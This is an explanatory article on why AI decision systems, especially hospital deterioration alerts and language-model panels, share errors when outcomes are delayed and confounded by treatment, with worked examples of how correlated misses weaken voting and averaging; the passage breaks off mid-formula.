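# Shared errors and diversity among AI decision systems when outcomes are delayed and confounded

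## AI decision systems, their errors and the outcomes they are judged by

AI decision systems are programs that turn the data on a case into a judgement somebody acts on, such as a risk score, a diagnosis, or a recommendation to treat or wait. Hospitals use many of them. A common one on ordinary wards is the deterioration alert, which uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments to warn staff when the patient looks likely to need intensive care or to die. The Epic Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals use, recalculates its score from 31 measurements every 15 minutes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied the index at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 out of 100 sent a message to the patient's nurse and physician.

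An alert system can miss a patient who is about to deteriorate or raise a false alarm for one who would have been fine. Hospitals can compare single products by how often they make each error. When several systems judge the same patients, it also matters whether they fail on the same people. Measuring this requires knowing which judgements were errors, which is hard in medicine because the outcome arrives late and staff have usually acted on the warning by then.

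### Panels and the case for redundancy

A panel, or ensemble, is a set of AI systems that judge the same case and whose answers are combined or compared. The simplest kind takes a vote. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a design in which AI "specialists" vote on each candidate diagnosis and may abstain. If the specialists who vote are unanimous and outnumber the abstainers, their answer stands. If most abstain, the design uses the first assessment by the system acting as the attending physician. If the specialists conflict, that system weighs their arguments instead of counting votes.

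In other panels, one system checks another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this a default instrument of AI oversight. One language model grades, filters or monitors the output of another, and nothing is flagged when the two agree. Neighbouring hospitals that buy different products form a looser arrangement. Nobody combines the scores, but the region's patients depend on several systems, and a patient missed by one hospital's alert may trigger another's after a transfer.

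A second alert can catch patients that the first one misses. If each alert misses one patient in five and their misses are independent, both will miss only one patient in twenty-five. Hospital multidisciplinary teams, which long predate AI, rest on a similar hope, since specialists from different fields are supposed to bring complementary information. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin et al., 2026) models its AI second opinions on these teams. The research it reviews on human teams finds that discussion often changes treatment, by amounts that depend heavily on who is in the room and how complete the information is. The paper concludes that consensus cannot be used as a proxy for quality. In its own benchmark, a single model plays every specialist in a given consultation, so there is little reason to expect independent mistakes.

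The argument for redundancy is stronger for panels that draw on several vendors, because it depends on the models failing on different cases. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that mixed-vendor teams recovered correct diagnoses that individual models had missed, and attributes this to differences in which cases each model got wrong.

### Errors, one case at a time

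Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, and 100 of them would deteriorate if untreated. The hospital runs three alert systems, and each misses 20 of those 100. The example leaves out false alarms for simplicity.

The example's miss rate is realistic. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, tested six scores, three AI products and three simple point systems, on the same 362,926 hospital stays. At the lower of two alarm thresholds, five of the scores missed between 16 and 18 of every 100 stays in which the patient went on to die on the ward or move to intensive care. The sixth missed 29. The example is less realistic in two other respects. Only 4.6% of the stays in the study ended in recorded deterioration, compared with 10% in the example. False alarms are also a substantial problem in practice, since between 81%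 and 90% of the stays that triggered an alert, depending on the score, had no recorded event.

The error indicator equals 1 when a system errs on a case and 0 when it does not. For the three alerts, it is 1 for each patient an alert misses and 0 for each it catches. Gorbett and colleagues use the same indicator for language models that judge whether claims are true. Each alert has twenty 1s across the 100 patients, so the three are equally good when judged singly, but they can miss different patients.

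Two alerts err independently when one missing a patient doesn't change the probability that the other misses that patient too. Since the second alert misses a fifth of all patients, it then also misses a fifth of the first alert's 20 misses, so 4 patients are missed by both. At the extremes, the alerts miss the same 20 patients or have no misses in common. Each alert's miss rate is 20% in all these cases, so testing the alerts separately cannot show which case holds.

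Error correlation measures how much more often two systems err on the same cases than their separate error rates would predict by chance. If two alerts each miss 20 of the same 100 patients, chance predicts 4 shared misses. If they share 10, that is 6 more than chance predicts. The largest possible excess is 16 (20 minus 4), and because the two alerts have equal miss rates, the correlation is 6/16, or about 0.38. A shared error is one that all or most members of a panel make on the same case. Averaging or voting cannot remove it because too few members disagree with the error to outvote it.

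An alert can only miss the 100 patients who would deteriorate, so independence between alerts has to be assessed within that group. If miss rates are instead calculated over all 1,000 admissions, each alert misses 2%, and chance alone would appear to produce 0.4 joint misses. Two independent alerts would jointly miss 4 patients, so including the other 900 would make them look as if they shared errors at ten times the chance rate.

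Agreement between systems is no substitute for any of this, because systems also agree when they are wrong in the same way. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives an example with four AI judges that rated medical answers. All four judged 31 of the answers appropriate. The stricter of two clinicians agreed on 74% of those, and the more lenient one on 84%. The sample is small and the clinicians differed, but by the stricter clinician's ratings, about one in four unanimous approvals was a shared error.

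### A patient who was flagged, treated and then well

Filling in the columns of 0s and 1s requires knowing which patients would have deteriorated. The hospital does not know this, and a single patient is enough to show the problem.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in ward patients with sepsis. When it sounds for one patient, staff immediately give her fluids and hydrocortisone, and her blood pressure holds. Her chart can't show whether the alert was correct, because it would look the same whether the treatment prevented shock or she was never going into shock and received drugs she did not need.

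| If untreated | Alert | What staff did | Recorded outcome | The alert was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Sounded | Treated in time | Well | Right |
| No shock | Sounded | Treated anyway | Well | Wrong |
| Shock | Silent | Nothing extra | Shock | Wrong |
| Shock | Silent | Treated on a nurse's suspicion | Well | Wrong |

Nobody can tell the first row from the second. The last row is just as much of a problem for anyone counting misses, because the alert failed but a nurse made up for it, so a reviewer working from the chart would score the lack of an alert as correct. In a panel, a second alert can have the same effect as the nurse. When it catches a patient whom the first one missed, the treatment that follows hides the first one's error.

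A patient's untreated outcome is what would have happened to her without the extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, write it as Y(0), the outcome under standard care alone, and write Y(1) for the outcome with the additional intervention. Each patient has both outcomes, but only one can be observed. Their motivating case is TREWS, a sepsis alert meant to predict Y(0). Once a clinician orders antibiotics in response to the alert, Y(0) can no longer be observed for that patient. The recorded outcome is confounded, meaning that it reflects treatment or selection as well as the condition the system was meant to predict.

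The evidence suggests that alerts change outcomes enough to distort the record used to judge them. Gallo and colleagues compared Stanford patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it, two groups that should otherwise be alike. They estimated that, for patients at the threshold, the alert and the bedside huddle it prompted cut rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. The interval around that estimate is wide (0.8 to 20.1 points), and no comparable difference appeared in data from before the alert went live. NEJM Clinician summarises a larger and stronger test, a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a different warning system. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in those without. These studies show that alerts alter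 outcomes on average, but they cannot show which flagged patients recovered because of the alert.

Acting on a prediction can also increase the number of recorded events. The Epic index predicts a combination of outcomes, including a call to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to a ward in an emergency. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes 11 New Jersey hospitals where the index sent automatic messages directly to these teams. Calls among high-risk patients then rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, while deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. This was a before-and-after comparison and staff also received training, so the changes cannot all be attributed to the index. But anyone who treated a rapid response call as proof of deterioration would have counted calls triggered by the alert as evidence that the alert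 was correct.

Error counts depend on the reference outcome, which is the record treated as the right answer. Often it records a decision someone made. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) scores an AI agent for intensive care partly on whether it anticipated new starts of treatments such as mechanical ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. Those starts are precisely timed and easy to find in the data, but they record what a clinician thought the patient needed, so an agent that anticipates a mistaken decision is still scored as correct.

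Selection produces a related gap. Outcomes are called selective labels when people observe them only for cases that received a particular decision. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses the textbook example of lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) lists the diagnosis of patients among the fields with the same problem. For a deterioration alert, staff observe the untreated outcome only for patients who got no extra treatment. Since staff act on alarms, those are mostly patients whom the alert scored as low risk, which leaves the least evidence about patients it scored as high risk.

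A delayed outcome is one that becomes known only after many further decisions have been made, so the number of decisions made in the meantime matters more than the number of days. The outcome of the six-hour sepsis forecast is known quickly, but *Predicting 7-Year Survival in Individuals with Chronic Spinal Cord Injury* concerns an outcome that a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would see only after admitting 84,000 more patients. During such a wait, the software can appear to be working normally. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance may decline while processor and memory readings stay normal. Delay also makes confounding worse, because a longer gap between prediction and outcome leaves more time for somebody to treat the patient.

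So the example's figure of 100 patients who would deteriorate if untreated is an assumption. Once the hospital starts acting on its alerts, it does not know this number.

### Fragility and three questions

Fragility is the tendency of a group of systems to fail together when one kind of case or one change in conditions defeats them all. The usual example is a region that plants a single crop and can lose everything to one blight. Hospitals across NHS England face a similar risk because they monitor adult patients with the same tool, NEWS2, a point score based on vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. In any of those hospitals, the score could miss a patient whose decline shows first in a blood test.

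Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their collective decisions can get worse, even without a shock and even if the algorithm is the most accurate choice for each of them alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. It accepts that several algorithms carry more information than one, provided the single algorithm is no better than each of those it replaces. This condition matters to a hospital, which may well have to choose between one good alert and three mediocre ones.

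The three-alert hospital therefore faces three questions. The first is why the alerts would miss the same patients if different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to think they might. It found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, that gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. The second question is how the hospital would detect a shared miss when treatment has altered the outcomes that would expose it and some of those outcomes have yet to arrive. The third is whether it would help to replace one of the alerts with a different kind of system. That depends on diversity, meaning that the systems get different patients wrong, which choosing a different vendor does not guarantee.

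## Why separately built systems make the same mistakes

The example hospital bought its three alerts from three companies. Even if those companies never saw one another's code, their alerts can miss the same patients because all three companies learn from hospital records. Those records reflect how doctors treated people, what insurers paid for and which tests somebody thought to order, and switching vendors doesn't change that. Other causes of shared errors depend at least partly on the vendor, such as a common base model or training data. Several good systems can also fail together on a patient whose chart shows no sign of trouble or whose case is hard.

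### Past treatment in the training data

In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project needed to know the asthmatics' risk without treatment, but its data confounded that risk with the effect of intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

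Several quite different methods learned the same pattern. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each characteristic of the patient, also scored asthma as protective. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to the project's data, one that adds up a curve for each characteristic, and found the pattern again. They are certain that the project's neural networks had learned it too, although nobody could inspect them to check. For that reason, the project did not use the networks on patients, even though they were its most accurate models. A panel of these methods would have seemed varied, but every member would have underestimated the risk to patients with asthma.

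Ordinary testing would not have caught the error, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. On such data, treating asthma as protective should make a model more accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods by AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The five scores ran from 0.843 to 0.857, and the model in which they could see the asthma pattern scored highest.

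All of these models learned from one project's patients, so the case shows that changing the method does not remove the error, but it is weaker evidence about whether changing the hospital would. Doctors elsewhere take asthma seriously too, and a company that trains on their records may well find the same pattern. Asthma is probably not the only condition that misleads models this way. The additive model also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains both. Vendors that retrain on outcomes their own alerts have altered can pick up further errors of this kind.

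### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Developers often lack data on what they want to predict, so they predict something close to it. If a whole industry uses the same substitute, its products will go wrong wherever that substitute differs from the intended target.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted their medical spending for the next year.

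The algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and the researchers suggest that barriers to getting care and worse treatment by the health system are likely reasons. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates Black patients' illness when it is used to measure how sick they are.

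A very sick woman who has trouble getting appointments will have low medical bills, so any program that predicts bills well will rank her low despite her illness. The better two such programs predict bills, the more closely they will agree about her, so improving them makes them more likely to share this error.

This cause extends well beyond one company. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A health system that used this evaluation to choose a second algorithm as a check on its first would have been selecting for the same error. Obermeyer and colleagues had scores from only one of the ten, so they could not count the patients that all ten underrated, but algorithms with the same target and the same test probably shared the problem.

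An experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues suggests that the choice of outcome to predict affects which patients an algorithm ranks as high-risk. They trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data, changing only that outcome. When the outcome was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year, the share was 26.7%. Doctors corrected very little, even though they saw extra information about the patients and had a say in who enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

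### Suspicion in the record

When a doctor suspects sepsis, she orders blood cultures and a lactate test. The orders appear in the record within minutes, and an alert that uses the record can raise its score in response. If the patient turns out to have sepsis some hours later, the alert appears to have predicted it, but the score may have risen because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from data leakage, in which a model uses information from after the moment of prediction. The doctor's order was already in the record at that moment, so a check for leakage won't flag it. But when nobody suspects the condition, the patient has no cultures, no lactate and no extra observations, and every alert that relies on such signs will score her as low risk. The alerts then all miss the same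 patients the doctors miss, which are the cases the hospital bought the alerts to catch.

Records of the care team's activity can carry a great deal of information. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only these records and administrative data. The models had no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, yet they came close to published results for models that use the full record. Yang and colleagues also cite experiments in which neural networks favoured simple features and sometimes ignored complex ones that predicted better. An order for a lactate test, for example, is a much simpler clue than a slow drift across six vital signs. If the same preference holds for hospital data, it would explain why separate teams build models that rely on the same shortcut.

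The clearest clinical example is an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alert. Its AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

An updated version of the same product did far better. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. So a vendor can build an alert that is accurate even before clinicians have visibly reacted. The drop in AUC is at best a rough measure of how much an alert depends on those reactions, because excluding later predictions also changes which patients and times are tested. None of these figures compares two vendors' alerts on the same patients before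 clinicians suspected anything, which is the comparison the hospital with three alerts would want.

Clinicians' suspicion can also affect the reference outcome, because some complications are recorded only if a clinician looks for them. If nobody looks for a complication and none of the alert systems flags it, auditors can't count it as a shared miss.

### Common data, base models and vendors

Hospital habits affect every company that learns from hospital records, and companies can also build their systems from the same parts. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenization" for the danger that the same people get the bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Its main example is hiring, where a few vendors dominate the screening of applicants. One of them, HireVue, had 700 companies as customers. The paper's "component-sharing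 hypothesis" is that systems with common parts, such as training data or a base model, will fail the same people more often.

Researchers tested whether systems that share training data or a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, tend to fail the same people. They compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike on three datasets used to study fairness. Sharing a foundation model did not always do so, which surprised the researchers. The effect depended a good deal on how the developer adapted the model. Freezing it and training only a simple final layer led to more uniform failures than adjusting the model's own weights.

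The following year, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial products from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. It used eleven datasets, each with answers from three competing products. On one dataset of spoken digits, the three products got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings. The actual all-fail rate, the share of cases that every member of a panel gets wrong, was 12.9%.

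Improvements to individual products did little to reduce the failures that all three shared. When one product got better from one year to the next, on average only 10% of the cases it corrected were ones that both competitors were failing, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have corrected. In one of the Chinese-language datasets, Amazon's product corrected 78 cases that all three had failed, but newly failed 78 others that its competitors were already getting wrong. Toups and colleagues could not tell whether common components caused the shared failures, because the companies disclose so little about how they build their products.

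Language models allow a larger test, since hundreds of them have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers more than 350 models, mostly from two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
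| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

A regression estimates each effect with the others held fixed. On Helm, where many of the models are proprietary, accuracy matters about six times as much as whether the same company made the models. A hospital that buys the most accurate product from each vendor may therefore end up with products that make the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, where most models are open and many are derived from others, belonging to the same model family matters more than accuracy.

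The 60% figure measures how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong on the same question. Two deterioration alerts that both miss a patient always give the same wrong answer, because an alert can miss her in only one way. The random baseline also favors the claim that the models are similar, since multiple-choice questions usually have a tempting wrong option that two systems with nothing in common could both choose.

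Other studies have examined whether the errors fall on the same cases. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about images, from eight families of models with a common architecture and training method. On 20,001 questions, the correlation of results averaged 0.67 for two models in the same family and 0.53 for two in different families, so most of the correlation remained across families. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent ones. Grouping the models by their errors alone partly recovered the families.

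*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. The study tested small models from four families on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models of different families. The study traced the similarity between runs to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that raters preferred. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one openly documented model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version with 70 billion.

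This result matters for panels in which one model plays all the specialists, but it is weaker evidence about models from separate vendors. A model that gives the same answer every time makes errors that are perfectly correlated across runs, so part of the rise in correlation may just mean that training made each model more consistent. The experiment does not show two companies' models becoming more alike. Preference optimisation could have that effect if the companies' raters have similar tastes, but that is still a conjecture.

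In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

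That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same outcome enters both errors, so even forecasters with nothing in common will have correlated errors. Suppose two people independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1 as forecasts for events that are equally likely to happen or not. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation of their errors is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. The three models forecast much better than these two people, which should lower this baseline correlation, but it does not fall to zero.

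Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A constant bias does not affect a correlation, but averaging the three models would not remove it. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text, because human forecasts made before ChatGPT existed erred on similar topics. That comparison covers only five topics, so it is only weak evidence.

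### The same chart

Alerts in one hospital mostly read the same patient chart. If entries are late or missing, the alerts can all be wrong at once, however differently their makers built them.

Creatinine, a waste product in the blood that doctors use to check how well the kidneys are filtering, is a good example. Yang and colleagues point out that it can lag behind a loss of filtration by hours to days. During that time, the result still looks reassuring even though the kidneys are failing. Every alert that relies on creatinine uses the same misleading result, so adding another such alert doesn't correct the error.

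Missing measurements can do the same harm. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, a 0 stood for any measurement that staff had not taken or had assumed to be normal. The heart rate was 0 for 91% of the patients. Most patients also had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, another kidney test, and the model lowered their predicted risk because of it. This is usually sensible, since doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. But if a patient looks well and isn't, the missing test still lowers her predicted risk, and any system that has learned the same convention will make the same mistake.

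Better training on the same inputs cannot remove this kind of error, because the information was not in the record in time for the alerts. A system with another source, such as the continuous signal from a bedside monitor, might flag the patient. It is hard to say how many of the shared misses in real hospitals come from late or missing inputs, and neither of these works includes an estimate.

### Patients who are hard for any system

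Systems can have correlated errors without sharing any flaw. Suppose that, of the 100 patients who would deteriorate in the earlier example, 50 are easy to identify and 50 are hard. Each alert misses 5% of the easy patients and 35% of the hard ones, still 20 in total. If the alerts err independently within each group, two alerts will miss about 6 of the same patients, compared with 4 if their errors were independent across all 100. The error correlation is 0.14, due entirely to the difference in difficulty between the two groups of patients.

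For differences in difficulty alone to produce a strong correlation, the mix of easy and hard patients has to be more extreme. Two alerts would share 10 of their 20 misses if each missed 62% of the 25 hardest patients and 6% of the rest. Toups and colleagues tried the same kind of explanation on the commercial products they studied. They also needed an extreme mix to fit the data, with about a quarter of the cases roughly three and a half times as hard as average. They call these values quite extreme and conclude that difficulty is only part of the explanation.

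Ten people had labelled the emotion in each of a set of photographs of faces, and disagreement among them served as a measure of difficulty. All three products failed more often on photographs where people disagreed, but the products also failed together on some that nearly everybody labelled the same way.

A second check used 656 images of skin lesions for which a biopsy had settled whether the lesion was malignant. Where two dermatologists both got the image right, two AI models erred together no more often than chance predicts. Where both dermatologists were wrong, the models' errors did coincide. That fits the idea that some lesions are hard for anyone. (The two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, so human second opinions are no guarantee of independence.)

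But skin colour complicates this. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than chance predicts, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. If dark skin simply made lesions harder to judge, their errors should have clustered there too. The models seem to have shared a weakness that the dermatologists did not have. These figures are rough because they come from only two models and 656 images, split into three skin-tone groups.

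*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the claim that systems share flaws. It reanalyses the two leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that a system answers a question correctly is Φ(aθ + d). Here θ is the system's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. Given these quantities, the model treats all systems as independent, so any remaining correlation is more than ability and difficulty can explain. On Helm, very little correlation remained, and for some pairs it was slightly negative. Most of the apparent similarity could therefore be due only to some questions being easier than others.

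Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the Helm models are independent, because their method can mistake a shared flaw for difficulty. It estimates how hard a question is from how many systems get it wrong, so if all the systems fail the same questions because of the same flaw, it will label those questions hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed to have almost nothing in common beyond what difficulty explained. The similarity became visible as they added other companies' models. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, the models formed two clusters even after the analysis had allowed for difficulty. The clusters matched who had built the models and what they had built them from, not subject matter.

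Jo and colleagues also prove that some set of hidden case characteristics can explain away any pattern of shared errors. The data alone therefore cannot determine how much of the shared error comes from case difficulty, so someone has to decide what should count as a hard case. For example, an asthmatic with pneumonia is a very hard case for a model trained on the 1990s records, but not for a doctor who knows why the asthmatics in those records survived.

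Every alert may miss a patient because the systems learned from the same confounded outcomes, as with the asthmatic, or because the patient's chart gives no warning. The miss is just as bad for the patient either way, but the hospital should care about the cause because it affects what to do next. Replacing an alert could help the asthmatic, provided the new system learned from something other than the same confounded outcomes. It will do little for a patient whose chart gives no warning.

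The opposite worry is that systems disagree too much, which researchers call multiplicity. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still give different answers about the same person, so her outcome depends on which model somebody happened to buy. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested both worries on 50 language models, using six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt. They found some support for each, but the results did not clearly favor either. The models resembled one another, but they rarely shut a person out systematically and left her no recourse. Rewording the prompt made even a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

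*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated hiring at twenty firms. Each firm ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if each firm had picked its interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% figure is not a count of errors.

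These results conflict less than they appear to. Any three systems from a pool of 50 all fail on every case that the whole pool gets wrong, and usually on many more, so a finding that total failure is rare in a large pool is only limited reassurance for a hospital with three alerts. Systems can also make similar errors and still disagree. If two alerts each miss 20 patients, 10 of them the same, they disagree about 20 patients and both miss 10.

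## What shared errors do to a vote

The main argument for letting several systems vote is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785 about groups that choose between two answers by majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

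The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the right answer with probability p. Over many tosses, the share of right answers settles near p, so the majority ends up right if p is above one half. In that case, the majority's error with n voters is at most e^(−2n(p−½)²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*). Each of the example hospital's alerts misses 20 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate. If such alerts missed patients independently, a majority vote would miss 10.4 patients with three alerts, 2.0 with nine, and 0.1 with 21.

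Voters who never meet can still violate the independence assumption, because they may rely on the same evidence or have learned to think in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usually makes their errors positively correlated. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. For example, a late creatinine result can mislead all the alerts that read the same chart.

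Considering only cases in which the shared evidence is the same may well make the voters' remaining errors independent, but it can break the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is right more often than not. Among patients whose creatinine lags behind their failing kidneys, for example, most of the alerts will be wrong about most of the patients. A later version of the theorem allows the evidence to mislead most voters in some cases, provided it helps them more often than it misleads them. Under this version, even an enormous group stays fallible. As the group grows without bound, the majority becomes right in every case where the evidence favours the truth and in half the cases where it favours neither answer.

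### Ten patients whom every alert misses

A majority vote of three alerts misses a patient when at least two of the alerts miss her. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, where the second term, 0.008, is the probability that all three miss her. On average, the vote misses 10.4 of the 100 patients, including 0.8 for whom no alert sounds.

Now suppose that every alert misses the same 10 of the 100 patients. Each alert also misses 10 of the other 90, independently of the other alerts, so each still misses 20 in total. The majority vote misses the 10 shared patients plus about 3.1 of the other 90, or 13.1 in all. No alert sounds for 10.1 patients. Any two alerts have 11.1 misses in common, compared with 4 if all their misses were independent, so their error correlation is (11.1 − 4)/16, or 0.44.

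With the ten shared misses, the vote is only slightly worse, missing 13.1 patients instead of 10.4, but the number of patients with no alert at all is about 13 times as high. When the misses were independent, 9.6 of the 10.4 missed patients had a single alert, so a nurse who checked single alerts could have found nearly all of them. With the shared misses, the same check would find only 3.0 of the 13.1.

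Shared misses also make the three alerts agree more often. They disagree about 27 of the 100 patients, compared with 48 when the misses are independent. Staff who judged the panel by how often its alerts agreed would prefer the panel with shared misses, although it misses more patients.

Adding more alerts of the same kind doesn't help the ten patients. A majority vote of 21 alerts would miss almost exactly 10 patients, compared with 0.1 if all the misses were independent. No rule for combining the alerts can catch a patient for whom none of them fires unless it also flags every other patient for whom none fires.

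### The effective number of systems

Some panels average risk scores instead of counting votes. Suppose there are n systems, each system's score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two systems have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² from the systems individually, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

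σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding systems shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, so the variance of the panel's average cannot fall below ρσ².

The average of m independent systems would have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of systems, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), which approaches a limit of 1/ρ as n grows. At the correlation of 0.44 in the example, three alerts are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2.25.

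Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works through a more extreme case, in which the biases of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores removes bias about as well as averaging the scores of 1.1 independent judges would. Each judge's score also varies by chance from one occasion to the next. Averaging cuts this variation, which Arbuzov treats as independent between judges, to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's scores are therefore much steadier than a single judge's but almost as biased. A buyer who tests a product by checking that it gives similar scores twice could mistake this steadiness for accuracy.

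The variance formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every case. If all the systems overestimate risk by b on average, the expected squared error of their mean estimate is b² plus the variance, and a larger panel reduces only the variance.

### How low a large panel's error can go

An alert either sounds or stays silent, so its errors need a different model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, borrow one from the analysis of credit risk, where many loans can default together. They assume that each system has an unobserved score on each case:

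Z = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε

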